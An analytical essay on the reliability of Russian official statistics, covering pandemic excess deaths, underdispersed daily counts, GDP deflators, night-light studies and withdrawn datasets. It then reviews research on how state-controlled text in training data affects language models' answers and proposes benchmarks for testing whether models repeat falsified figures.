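The estimate of excess deaths varies by more than 80,000 depending on the baseline, but it is far above the announced toll in every case. Even the upper end of Rosstat's forecast range, 1.83 million deaths, leaves an excess of 294,000. The agency published that forecast before the pandemic, so nobody could have chosen its figures to make the government look better or worse.

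Karlinsky and Kobak's published estimate is about 500,000 excess deaths in Russia from March 2020 to the end of April 2021, with a standard error of 33,000. That is 4.5 times the 110,000 deaths announced. For 2021 they reused the 2020 baseline instead of continuing the downward trend. If deaths would have kept falling without the pandemic, their estimate is slightly too low.

### Other reasons for extra deaths

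Excess deaths include more than deaths from infection. Overloaded hospitals may fail to save patients with other illnesses, and lockdowns can change the number of people who die of flu, in road accidents or by suicide. Wars and heat waves also add deaths. Karlinsky and Kobak judged the size of these effects from countries where one of them stood out.

Belgium's weekly deaths roughly doubled at the peak of its first wave, yet almost all the extra deaths appeared in its COVID-19 count, so strained hospitals can't have caused many other deaths. Australia, New Zealand and Uruguay locked down while little of the virus was circulating, and deaths there fell, mainly in winter. From these countries and some European data, Karlinsky and Kobak estimated that suppressing flu alone can cut a year's deaths by 3 to 6 per cent. Accidents, murders, suicides and overdoses changed a year's deaths by no more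 than about 1 per cent.

Suppressing flu lowers excess deaths, so a country that counts its COVID-19 deaths perfectly should report somewhat more of them than its excess deaths. Belgium, France and Germany did, with ratios of excess to reported deaths of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4. Russia's excess was 28 per cent of a normal year's deaths, far too much for accidents or suicides to explain. Heat explains a little of it at most. Kobak notes that a heat wave may have caused around 10,000 excess deaths in the Urals and western Siberia one July.

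A high ratio can still arise without anyone inventing numbers. Peru's ratio was 2.7 until June 2021, when the government widened its definition of a COVID-19 death and revised its earlier figures. The ratio fell to 1.0, and the correlation between weekly reported deaths and weekly excess deaths rose from 0.87 to 0.99. This is good evidence that the excess consists of COVID-19 deaths. Peru's case also means that Russia's ratio of 4.5 could in principle come from a very narrow definition and too little testing.

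### Daily counts that vary too little

In *Underdispersion*, Kobak (2022) looked for signs of deliberate alteration in the daily counts. If everyone in a large country has some small chance of dying from a disease on a given day, and the deaths are independent of one another, the daily total follows a Poisson distribution. In that distribution the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, equals the mean. In a country with an average of about 795 deaths a day, the daily count should therefore typically differ from that average by about $\sqrt{795}$, or 28 deaths.

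Real counts should vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, because one crowded party can infect many people at once, epidemics grow and shrink, and many offices register fewer deaths at weekends. A series whose variance stays well below the Poisson level is therefore suspicious.

In the first week of September 2021, Russia reported 792, 795, 790, 798, 799, 796 and 793 daily deaths. The mean is 794.7 and the variance is 10.6, but chance alone would give a variance of about 795. Kobak simulated a million such weeks, and only seven had a variance that low. The United States reported between 1,185 and 2,010 deaths a day in the same week, with a variance above 130,000.

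Kobak then tested 237 countries and territories over 100 weeks. To limit false alarms, he flagged a country only if it failed the test in at least 15 weeks or in four weeks in a row. A country reporting honestly had a 0.0007 probability of being flagged by chance, which would give about 0.2 false alarms among the 237. The test flagged 17 countries for their death counts, including Russia, Belarus, Turkey, Egypt and Venezuela, and three more for their case counts. Weekly totals for Belarus and Nicaragua also varied too little. Nicaragua had reported exactly one death a week since the beginning of 2021.

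Within Russia, the test flagged 82 of the 85 regions, many of them for much longer than the 12 weeks it flagged for the country as a whole. It flagged none of the 60 public health jurisdictions in the United States. The test works better on small places because growth in an epidemic changes their daily counts by less. If an epidemic grows by 10 per cent in a week, a national count of 800 deaths a day rises by 80, which is enough to hide a suspicious lack of noise, but a regional count of 10 a day rises by only one. This advantage holds as long as the counts aren't so small that a week of accurate data could consist mostly of zeros and ones.

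A laboratory running at full capacity would also report nearly the same number of cases every day. Kobak considers this unlikely to explain much, because most of the flagged series counted deaths, which are far fewer than cases, and because many countries had reported higher numbers in earlier weeks. An official might also hold back some of Monday's deaths to report on Tuesday, which would make the daily figures false but leave the monthly total correct.

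The low-variation test can't distinguish this kind of smoothing from a real undercount, but comparing reported deaths with excess deaths can. In Kobak's data, the eight countries with the highest ratios of excess to reported deaths had all failed the low-variation test. The correlation between the two measures across 113 countries was only 0.41, mostly because many countries undercount without manipulating their data, so their counts fluctuate normally. A country can also pass the test by adding random noise to invented numbers, which takes one line of code, though Russia's regions evidently didn't do this.

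### The registry and the causes of death

Officials can falsify a cause of death more easily than they can hide the death itself. Families need a certificate to bury a relative and settle an estate, so they report nearly every death to the registry office. Few people outside the health system care whether the certificate lists heart failure or COVID-19.

Khachaturov (2025) reports in *Can Official Russian Statistics Be Trusted?* that after a series of presidential decrees in May 2012, regional authorities moved deaths between categories to show the Kremlin some success. Suicides became "injuries of undetermined intent", and some deaths from circulatory disease became deaths from old age. By various estimates, such dubious codes now cover about 10 per cent of Russian deaths. This recoding does not change the total number of deaths.

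The incentive during the pandemic was similar. 10News quotes Olga Lazitski, a former Russian journalist, who said that local officials faced punishment for unflattering data because their superiors saw infections and deaths as signs of bad management. Her account fits the finding that the suspicious counts came from almost every region.

Other parts of the Russian state openly contradicted the daily toll. Rosstat counted 163,325 deaths due to COVID-19 in 2020, nearly three times the number the task forces had announced. At the end of that year Tatyana Golikova, a deputy prime minister, said the virus accounted for at least 80 per cent of excess deaths. Applied to the full-year excess of 358,000, her share gives about 287,000 deaths, five times the task forces' number.

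A 2026 study by Ekaterina Degtiareva and colleagues, reported in the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science's *Beyond COVID-19 deaths*, examined the causes listed on death certificates. They estimated more than a million excess deaths in Russia in 2020 and 2021, almost twice the number officially attributed to COVID-19. That ratio is much lower than 4.5, probably because they compared the excess with Rosstat's count by cause of death instead of the daily announcements. Cardiovascular disease made up about 60 per cent of the excess deaths that officials had not attributed to the virus. Degtiareva and colleagues think doctors misclassified many of these, while others were indirect, such as the deaths of heart patients who couldn't get treatment. The split is unknown, so nobody can say exactly how many COVID-19 deaths the official figures missed.

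Excess deaths are therefore a better label for Russian pandemic deaths than the daily toll, because they agree with three or four other kinds of evidence. But calculating them depends on the government continuing to publish total deaths. The Moscow Times' *Rosstat Stops Publishing Monthly Population Data Amid War Deaths, Demographic Crisis* (2025) reported that Rosstat's monthly report had omitted births, deaths, migration and population size for the first time. Rosstat had already dropped the regional breakdown earlier that year.

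According to Meduza's *Suppression of demographic data in Russia* (2025), Rosstat also declined to release the final mortality data for 2024, although Kobak and his colleagues had used the 2022 and 2023 editions in their calculations. In an interview that Meduza (2025) translated, a demographer said that only Kobak had received a clear explanation. Rosstat had written to him that a government directive, issued under a new law, prevented publication. War deaths are now much harder to measure from outside, and deaths in another pandemic would be too.

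### Official growth and other inflation rates

Russia reported real GDP growth of 3.6 per cent in 2023 and 4.1 per cent in 2024, while at war and under heavy sanctions. The main challenge to these figures concerns Rosstat's deflator. The Stockholm Institute of Transition Economics' *The Russian Economy in the Fog of War* (2024) argues that nobody should cite the official growth and inflation figures without warning that they are part of Russian propaganda. Mironenko's *Can we trust Russian economic statistics?* gives the institute's alternative estimate for 2023 as a fall of 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

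That range is wide because real growth is sensitive to the deflator. If the whole difference lies in prices, they must have risen 5.4 per cent more than Rosstat's deflator in one year to produce the milder figure ($1.036/0.983 = 1.054$), and 16 per cent more to produce the harsher one ($1.036/0.892 = 1.161$). Argentina's hidden inflation was about 11 per cent a year, so the hidden inflation implied by the institute's range runs from about half of Argentina's to well above it.

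The institute's *Financing the Russian War Economy* (2025) explains one way to estimate the missing inflation. In 2024, official inflation was 9.5 per cent and the central bank's interest rate was 21 per cent. The difference, the real interest rate, was more than 10 points, far above its historical level. If the real rate had been at its pre-war average, inflation would have been about 20 per cent.

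The result of this calculation depends mostly on the real interest rate it assumes. A central bank that wants to bring inflation down sets its rate well above inflation, and Russia's had unusual reasons to do so. The government was subsidising mortgages and steering cheap loans to arms makers, so the central bank's rate affected only part of the economy and had to be higher to slow inflation. In these conditions, the real rate could easily be 10 per cent without any falsification of the inflation figure.

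The institute's other evidence is better but is no longer available. ROMIR, a Russian polling and market research company, published an index of the cost of everyday consumer goods that ran far above official inflation throughout the period the institute examined. By 2025 the company had stopped publishing the index and removed past figures from its website, leaving only a description of the method. The institute can only speculate about why. The index also covers only groceries and household goods, which are just part of GDP. Nobody has tested ROMIR's method in a country with trusted price statistics, and it was this kind of test that made Cavallo's online index convincing in Argentina.

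As a rough illustration, suppose the deflator behind the 2024 growth figure of 4.1 per cent had risen by 9.5 per cent, like consumer prices. Output in current roubles would then have grown by 14.0 per cent ($1.041 \times 1.095 = 1.140$). If prices had instead risen by 20 per cent, real output would have fallen by 5 per cent, and if they had risen by 14 per cent, it would not have changed. But the institute concedes in its 2025 report that modest real growth is possible, given how much the government was spending on the war, and this is hard to reconcile with 20 per cent inflation across the whole economy.

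The Swedish government commissioned the 2024 analysis through its National Institute of Economic Research. Sweden supports Ukraine and argues for tighter sanctions, and a weak Russian economy helps that argument, so the analysis's estimates deserve the same suspicion as any figure that suits whoever reports it. The Russian government has an obvious interest in showing that its economy is strong.

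In *Seven mistakes in analyzing data from Russia* (September 2026), Voronenko notes that in 2026 Rosstat broadened its descriptions of the goods it tracks, for example by dropping the type of fabric for clothes and listing medicines by generic name. A price collector can now replace a wool coat with a polyester one and record a fall in price, which would lower measured inflation without anyone entering a false number. Voronenko also points out that real GDP can't be used to check inflation, since the same agency collects the prices, calculates the deflators and publishes the total in current roubles. The IMF then adjusts Rosstat's figure slightly and republishes it, and research centres treat the result as neutral.

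### Tests for invented numbers

In *Detecting irregularities in Russian economic statistics* (2024), Bank of Finland economist Heli Simola found irregularities and greater uncertainty in the Russian figures after the invasion, but no compelling evidence of extensive systematic manipulation. She thinks it would be risky to assume that the figures are deliberately made to look too good.

Mironenko reports testing the digits of 31 series, from wages and company profits to the price of Urals oil and federal spending, against Benford's law. She also checked whether pairs of series that normally move together, such as income and consumption or investment and construction, still did so. Rosstat's figures passed both tests. After the invasion, however, the monthly and quarterly budget figures from the finance ministry and the treasury stopped following Benford's law and lost their usual relationship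 with other indicators. The enormous rise in military spending could have caused both changes without any falsification.

She also compared Russian trade figures with those of other countries. A legal import from Germany should appear in both Russian and German customs records, and Moscow has no control over the German figure. The two rarely match exactly, because importing countries usually include freight and insurance, which should make their figure a few per cent higher, and because goods that pass through a third country may be recorded under the wrong partner.

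*Russian import statistics in the mirror of world exports* (Simola, 2012) compared Russia's import figures with its partners' export figures long before the war. The gaps were larger for individual products than for the total, and their size and direction varied by partner and product. Some came from goods recorded in the wrong category, while others seemed to come from deliberate misreporting. An importer who declares a low value to save on customs duty would produce such a gap, so a gap doesn't necessarily mean the government falsified its figures.

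Researchers have since come to use trading partners' records more to replace Russian data than to check them. Korhonen and Simola (2024), in *High-priority battlefield items and television sets*, had to study Russian imports using exporters' data because Russia no longer publishes detailed trade statistics. Researchers can compare partner records only with whatever totals Russia still releases.

Simola's tests mostly don't address the Stockholm institute's objection. If Rosstat understated inflation by 5 points, real income and real consumption would both be about 5 per cent too high, and the relationship between them would look normal. A wrong price index also rescales a whole table by one factor, which a Benford test can't detect. Trade records are in current dollars, so they contain no information about Russian consumer prices. Her results are good evidence that officials aren't making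 up individual numbers, but much weaker evidence that the price index isn't too low.

Khachaturov argues more broadly for trusting the GDP figures because national accounts are so interconnected that an invented number eventually conflicts with another. Researchers learned about the mortality codes and the pandemic toll through such conflicts. He knows of no serious evidence that Russia falsifies GDP growth. In his view the growth is real but consists mostly of weapons production, which raises output and inflation without making Russians better off. This explains growth under sanctions at least as well as falsification does. His argument supports the deflator less well, for the reason given above.

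### Three studies of Russia's night lights

In May 2026 the Swedish foreign minister, Maria Malmer Stenergard, wrote in the New York Times that Sweden's analysis of night lights implied an 8 per cent fall in Russian GDP between 2020 and 2024 (Ma, 2026, *Russia's economy is much worse than it seems*). Russia's official figures showed growth of about 13 per cent. If Sweden is right, official GDP for 2024 was about 23 per cent too high ($1.13/0.92 = 1.23$).

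That would be an extraordinary falsification. If Russia had exaggerated its growth by 35 per cent, Martinez's average for autocracies, the reported 13 per cent would correspond to actual growth of about 9.6 per cent, not a contraction. The claim is more surprising because it measures from 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when output was already low. Ma's account names neither the satellite sensor nor the method. Stenergard herself acknowledged that "not everyone agrees" with the Swedish assessment.

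Two other groups have studied Russia with satellite data and described their work in more detail. Hande, Patnaik and colleagues (2025), of the research group xKDR in India, found virtually no change in Russia's total light between 2022 and 2025, while Ukraine's fell by half (*Shedding light on the Russia-Ukraine War*). Barbakadze, Fidrmuc and colleagues (2026) found an overall slowdown in Russia after the invasion, in *Russia's Wartime Economy*, a working paper from the CESifo research network in Munich.

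| Study | Period | Area | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish government | 2020 to 2024 | Russia as a whole | GDP down 8 per cent |
| Hande and colleagues | January 2022 to January 2025 | Russia as a whole, and its regions | Lights unchanged, with a low in 2023 |
| Barbakadze and colleagues | Before and after February 2022 | Russia as a whole, and its regions | A slowdown, worst in the west and north-west |

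The difference in periods does not seem to explain much of the disagreement. Official growth was 7.8 per cent over 2023 and 2024 combined, which leaves about 5 per cent for 2021 and 2022, a period that includes both the recovery from the pandemic and the first year of war. Sweden and Hande and colleagues could both be right about light only if most of the dimming happened between 2020 and January 2022, before the war and during the recovery, or if lights were dim for most of 2024 and recovered by the following January, and neither seems likely.

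The difference may also come from how light is converted into GDP. With the elasticity of about 0.3 from Henderson and colleagues, a predicted 8 per cent fall in GDP requires lights to dim by roughly a quarter, compared with 8 per cent if the elasticity is one. Changing the elasticity can't support the claim if lights didn't dim at all. But because lights are noisy, the conversion makes "no change in lights" compatible with a fairly wide range of growth.

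Any study of the war years has to rely on the newer sensor, VIIRS, which detects LED street lamps poorly. How researchers clean the images matters more in Russia than almost anywhere else. In *The economies of Russia and Ukraine in the war*, Hande, Patnaik and colleagues (2025) had to correct for clouds, the northern lights and gas flaring (the burning of unwanted gas at wells), and they compared one January with the next. Using only January avoids the bright summer nights of the far north, but it leaves only a few data points, and snow reflects more street light upwards in some winters than in others.

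The result can depend heavily on which area is measured. Yamal-Nenets, the Arctic region that produces 90 per cent of Russia's gas, grew much brighter even though national gas production reportedly fell. Hande and colleagues read this as strong economic activity there. But if their correction missed some flaring, burning gas that Russia could no longer sell to Europe would also brighten the region, and the national total would hide a decline elsewhere. Hulényi, Barbakadze and colleagues, who summarised the CESifo work earlier in *Russia's Wartime Economy*, compare cities near the borders with the EU and Ukraine to cities in southern Russia. This comparison excludes gas fields, and the western cities declined while the southern ones held up.

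The studies agree much more about regions than about the national total. Hande and colleagues found that lights in Russian regions near Ukraine dimmed by between 10 and 58.8 per cent, while eastern regions grew by 8 to 18.56 per cent. They also found that growth reversed along the border with European countries that had imposed sanctions. Some of the dimming near Ukraine may come from blackouts and damage to the power supply, which are a poor guide to daytime factory output. Close to the front, lights held up surprisingly well, probably because armies bring their own lighting. The relationship between light and output changes differently from place to place in wartime, and a peacetime elasticity can't account for that.

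Hande and colleagues think the flat total points to a shrinking civilian economy, because military production had grown so much. That is plausible, but satellites can't confirm it because they can't distinguish the lights of a military factory from those of a civilian one. The lights therefore give some reason to doubt growth of nearly 8 per cent over two years, but little reason to believe that the economy was 8 per cent smaller in 2024 than in 2020.

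### Two growth rates for industry in 2026

A new dispute concerns industrial output, and both conflicting figures are based on Rosstat data. The Moscow Times' *Russian Economists Raise Questions Over Industrial Output Data* reports that Rosstat put growth in the year to April 2026 at 1.9 per cent. Rosstat also publishes monthly growth rates, and compounding twelve of them should give the growth for the year. When the government-linked forecasting centre CMAKP did this, it got 6.1 per cent.

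Checking for such a conflict is convenient because it needs no outside data. The monthly and yearly figures are close in some industries, such as paper. For electrical equipment, the monthly figures imply growth of more than 10 per cent, while the yearly figure is a fall of more than 10 per cent. CMAKP estimates that total output in April was 11 per cent above its 2021 average, compared with Rosstat's 14.5 per cent. CMAKP had never recorded such a large gap before.

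Analysts at Raiffeisenbank call the growth implied by the monthly figures "clearly inconsistent with reality" but offer an innocent explanation. Rosstat had just moved its base year from 2018 to 2023, which changes the weight given to each industry. Two sets of figures can disagree until Rosstat has recalculated both on the new basis, which the analysts expect it to do.

Sergei Aleksashenko, a former deputy chairman of the central bank, thinks Rosstat is substantially exaggerating short-term growth because the country's leaders pay most attention to it. That would be an incentive, but most news reports quote the yearly rate, and an agency that wanted to flatter the government would be unlikely to leave that rate at 1.9 per cent. The base year seems the more likely cause. If Rosstat revises the monthly figures and they compound to about 1.9 per cent, that will support the analysts. If the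 gap persists long after the change of base, Aleksashenko's explanation will become much more plausible. Until then, anyone building a dataset should use the yearly rates rather than build an index from the monthly ones.

### Withdrawn datasets

Mironenko reports that Russian authorities removed almost 600 datasets from government websites between the invasion and Simola's 2024 study. By then, they no longer published figures for foreign trade, reserves or oil production, and older data on officials' pay, government purchasing and migration had disappeared. FREE Policy Briefs' *Russia's Data Warfare* (2023) attributes most of the missing trade, budget and financial series to the central bank and the ministries, and argues that the resulting uncertainty helps Russian propaganda portray sanctions as useless.

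Governments have more reason to hide bad news than good news, so the data series they keep publishing will on average look better than the ones they stop publishing. Estimating Russia's missing 2025 death count by extending the falling trend from 2015 to 2019 would leave out soldiers killed in the war.

Analysts can rebuild some missing series from other official records, but the results are less certain. Russia has withdrawn its figures for crude oil, petrol and diesel output, but oil companies pay a tax on what they extract, so analysts estimate crude output by dividing the tax receipts by the tax due per tonne. Voronenko considers the receipts reliable but warns that the state sets the tax rates, coefficients and deductions in the formula. For example, if receipts are 600 billion roubles and the effective tax is 20,000 roubles a tonne, output is 30 million tonnes. If analysts miss a deduction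 that lowers the effective tax to 18,000 roubles, they will still estimate 30 million tonnes when the true figure is 33.3 million.

In November 2026 hackers claimed to have gained access to some of Rosstat's unpublished data. *Russia's statistics agency confirms cyberattack claimed by Belarusian and Ukrainian hackers* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Belarusian Cyber Partisans and a pro-Ukrainian group, Silent Crow, said they had spent months inside the agency's network before wiping its servers. Rosstat confirmed an attack but said it had found no evidence that anyone had compromised its databases. A few days later, The Moscow Times' Russian service reported that most of the statistics in Excel files on Rosstat's website were missing. The pages still listed the files, but the links led to an error message.

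The hackers released eight documents, according to The Insider's *Pro-Ukraine hackers release files stolen from Russia's Rosstat* (2026). One is a letter telling officials to leave the occupied Ukrainian regions of Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson out of national statistics and to restrict their data to official use. A spreadsheet puts unpaid wages in occupied Donetsk at 3.13 billion roubles on 1 May 2023. Rosstat's published national total for that date was 695.5 million, so including this one region would have made it five and a half times as large.

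If the documents are genuine, they show selective coverage more than false numbers. Leaving out a territory is a legitimate choice of method when the omission is noted in the published table, and much of the world doesn't regard these regions as part of Russia. Dataset builders still need to know about the omission, because a model relating Russian wage arrears to the government's war spending would be trained on a total that excludes the worst-affected region. The hackers also say they took a database of every death registered in Russia from the start of the invasion to August 2026. Researchers can test its authenticity by comparing it with the totals Rosstat published before 2025, which a genuine database would have to match.

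## Language models, state-controlled text and official figures as benchmark answers

In China and Russia, the state that publishes the official figures also controls most of the news that reports them, and language models learn from that news. Researchers have shown that training on state-controlled news makes models' answers more favourable to governments. Nobody seems to have tested whether it also makes models repeat falsified numbers. Benchmarks test models on official figures directly, but they treat those figures as correct.

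### State-coordinated text in training data

The main evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in Nature in May 2026. They began with two collections of text that the Chinese state had written or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then looked for copies of this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

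They compared documents by the five-word sequences they share. If every sequence occurs once in a document, the similarity of a web page with $n_A$ sequences and an article with $n_B$, of which $s$ are the same, is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n_A n_B}}.$$

Waight and colleagues counted a pair as a match if its overlap score reached 0.2. A page and an article with 400 sequences each would need at least 80 in common to match, which is hard to do without copying.

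About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the total. That is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the search term. The search terms included words for the economy and development, so some of the matching text probably describes economic performance. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would leave most of the state-coordinated text in the data.

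Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested the companies' models for memorised text. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced something very close to the last ten. The models did so for between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, even though official prose is full of set expressions, because the researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones.

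### How the text changes a model's answers

State-controlled text may appear in training data without affecting what a model tells its users, so Waight and colleagues tested its effect by giving extra training to copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. One copy trained on scripted news, one on other state-controlled news about the same topics, and one on random Chinese web pages without the state-coordinated text. For each of 144 questions about Chinese politics, a separate model, GPT-4o, then compared each copy's answer with the original model's and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra training had no effect, each copy's answers would be picked about half the time.

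After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy won almost 80 per cent of comparisons. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy. Training on random web pages also made answers more favourable, though by less, so some of the effect comes from reading Chinese text of any kind. The difference between the copies therefore better measures the effect of the state's own text.

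This experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Text used late in training tends to influence a model more, and the extra articles came last. In a commercial model, the same articles would be scattered through a far larger amount of text, most of it in English.

Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that the judges, nine research assistants, could not tell which language each came from, and the judges chose the more favourable answer in each pair. They chose the answer to the Chinese version 75.3 per cent of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance, when it was about another subject. Questions that real users had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites gave similar results, with a language model as the judge.

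People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English, regardless of what the state does. Comparing languages cannot separate this difference from the effect of state media, so the case for state influence depends on combining the comparison with the Llama experiment.

### The comparison across 37 countries

If control of the media is the cause, the same pattern should appear in other countries where the state controls the press. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their official language, so that other countries' media would have little influence on text in that language. They asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in the official language and in English, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

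The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was the more favourable one. In the freest countries, answers differed little between the languages, or were slightly less favourable in the national language. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test on current models and reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries. He also found that newer models complete the state-coordinated phrases much more often than older ones.

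This is a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways. Countries with little press freedom also tend to be poorer and to have less text online, and a model might write blander, more polite prose in a language it handles poorly. Waight and colleagues checked for this by asking about the United States and China in each of the languages. The pattern did not appear for those questions, so it is specific to a country's own government. The check does not separate the effect of what state media publish from the effect of what censors remove, and they count both as media control.

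In UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, co-author Margaret Roberts says the study provides no evidence that AI companies wanted to please these governments or that the governments had chatbots in mind.

### Favourable answers and false numbers

The studies of models' answers measure tone. Judges decided which of two answers was more favourable to a government, but nobody checked the numbers in them. An answer's tone doesn't show whether its figures are accurate, since a model could criticise China's government while quoting an inflated growth rate. State media routinely report official growth figures, so state-media text in training data probably contains them, but that doesn't mean models learn them.

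One experiment suggests that a model can learn a false story without learning the number in it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used Facebook posts from January 2020 which said that police in New South Wales, Australia, had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over fires and charged 24 over allegedly deliberate fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked for summaries and briefings about the fires using prompts that did not mention the claim.

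The copies trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. They did so even when they no longer recalled the inflated count. The misleading wording also produced the claim when the training posts gave the correct figure of 24. The sample is small, and the three false-post copies varied widely, with 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12. Still, a model's tone seems to be a poor guide to which numbers it recalls.

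In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) tested numbers, though not official statistics. They asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, how many people had died in particular Israeli and Turkish airstrikes. Its figures were 34 per cent lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. In both languages they were higher than the figures in Arabic news reports of the same strikes, which suggests that the model was not simply repeating each side's version. Steinert and Kazenwadel think it was giving death tolls from other, more famous attacks. A gap between languages can therefore arise even if the model never learned a false figure for the event.

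NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots repeated false pro-China claims 24 per cent of the time in English and 33 per cent in Mandarin. The claims were false stories, not statistics, and some prompts were designed to get the chatbots to repeat them.

### An experiment on falsified figures

Researchers could test the question directly, using quantities for which both an official figure and a well-supported independent one exist. Let $o$ be the official figure, $t$ the independent one and $m$ the model's answer. The score

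$$s = \frac{\ln m - \ln t}{\ln o - \ln t}$$

is 1 if the model gives the official figure and 0 if it gives the independent one. Logarithms make the score depend on ratios, so that deaths and inflation rates can share a scale.

Russia's official daily announcements of COVID-19 deaths in 2020 added up to 57,019, while total deaths exceeded the trend by about 358,000. A model that answered 57,019 would score 1, and one that gave the state statistics agency's later count of 163,325 would score 0.43. The questions would have to ask how many people died, because the announced toll is the right answer to a question about what Russia announced.

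Asking each question in Russian and in English would show whether models are more likely to give the official figure in the national language. The test would also need honest figures that governments have since replaced, such as Nigeria's GDP before the 2014 revision. If models were just as likely to give those as falsified figures, the likely explanation would be that old numbers stay on the web, and state control would have little to do with it.

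The main obstacle to comparing how often a model gives official answers in two languages is the scarcity of well-documented falsified figures. Distinguishing a rate of 50 per cent in one language from 40 per cent in the other takes nearly 400 independent questions in each, though asking the same questions in both would reduce this number. Argentina's false price index alone supplies dozens of months, but they are hardly independent, because a model that has learned that the index was falsified can apply this to every month.

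An experiment with invented data avoids this problem and can show cause and effect. Researchers could make up several hundred provinces, write news articles giving an official growth rate for each, and write a few others giving a critic's lower estimate. They would train copies of a small model on different ratios of official to critical articles, perhaps 10 to 1 and 100 to 1. Comparing the copies would show how much repetition it takes for a model to give the official figure instead of the critic's.

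The questions should include tasks that use the number, such as working out whether wages in a province kept up with output. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capital cities until they preferred the false answer to a direct question at least 95.8 per cent of the time. In a game that relied on the same fact, the models chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Retraining on the truth restored the correct direct answers but did not fully correct their decisions. A test that only asks for the figure could therefore make a model seem more or less affected by false data than it is.

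### What models know of official figures

Models seem to remember very little about many countries' statistics, which limits how often they can repeat falsified figures from memory. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 questions about demographic and health statistics, such as fertility rates and census methods. They asked models each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models.

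| Accuracy on questions about | In English, % | In Nigerian Pidgin, % | In Hausa, % | In Igbo, % | In Yorùbá, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| The UK | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| The US | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

In English, the models scored about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on those about the UK and US. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered scores on the Nigerian questions by only 9 points. Letting the models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language barely changed their scores, so they were not failing to express something they knew. The three strongest models scored 66 to 79 per cent on the UK and US sets, but no model exceeded 31 per cent on Nigeria in any language.

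Part of the gap may come from how Afolabi and colleagues collected the answers. Nigerian statistics experts supplied the Nigerian answers, mostly from the tables of one long survey report. An AI research assistant found the British and American answers online, and the experts checked them. Where several figures could answer a question, the assistant probably picked one that was easy to find, and models are more likely to remember such figures. This would make the UK and US sets somewhat easier, though it is unlikely to explain a difference of 30 points.

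Afolabi and colleagues wrote 118 to 125 questions in English for each of the 54 African countries and put them to Claude Opus 5. The model scored 96 per cent on culture, 98 per cent on politics and 26 per cent on statistics. The researchers argue that it did worse on statistics because national figures are mostly in tables inside PDF files, while models learn mainly from running prose. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it by adding the tables to a model's training data.

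Language models answer numerical questions poorly even where statistics offices are well funded. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models on questions about 526 American counties. The best reached 56.8 per cent on questions about local life and events, but less than 15.5 per cent on numerical ones, such as a county's median income. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

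An older benchmark, WorldBench, asks models to recall World Bank indicators such as GDP and literacy for more than 180 countries. *BRoverbs* (2025), a paper on how well models understand Portuguese proverbs, reports that errors in WorldBench were notably higher for poorer countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa. Some of that error may come from the answer key. A model that recalled Nigeria's 2013 GDP as it stood before the 2014 revision would give a figure 47 per cent below the revised one, and the benchmark would count this as a recall error.

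Language models seem to remember American national figures well enough to distort forecasting tests. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) examined whether models asked to forecast US growth from an earlier date would follow an instruction to ignore later events. Three of them, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, showed signs that they might not. This is indirect evidence of recall, since the test did not ask the models for past figures. If models also remember another country's falsified growth rates, a forecasting test on past years would reward them for repeating those rates.

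Language models are most likely to memorize false figures that the press repeats constantly, as it does with China's national growth rate. They may never memorize a falsified vaccination rate for a small country.

### What the answer key treats as correct

Afolabi and colleagues call official statistics "unambiguous, citable ground truth". Using them as benchmark answers is reasonable for testing whether models know what a statistics office published, but less suitable for testing whether they know the actual conditions in the country.

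Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from the 2024 Demographic and Health Survey, so any fault in that household survey would affect many of those 81 in the same direction. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get many items right by memorising a single table.

For the 54-country set, a program fetches the statistics from the World Bank and the survey programme, so no model can invent an answer. Because sources disagree, Afolabi and colleagues used one source per indicator for all countries. They give the example of the total fertility rate (the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates), which differs between the World Bank and national survey reports.

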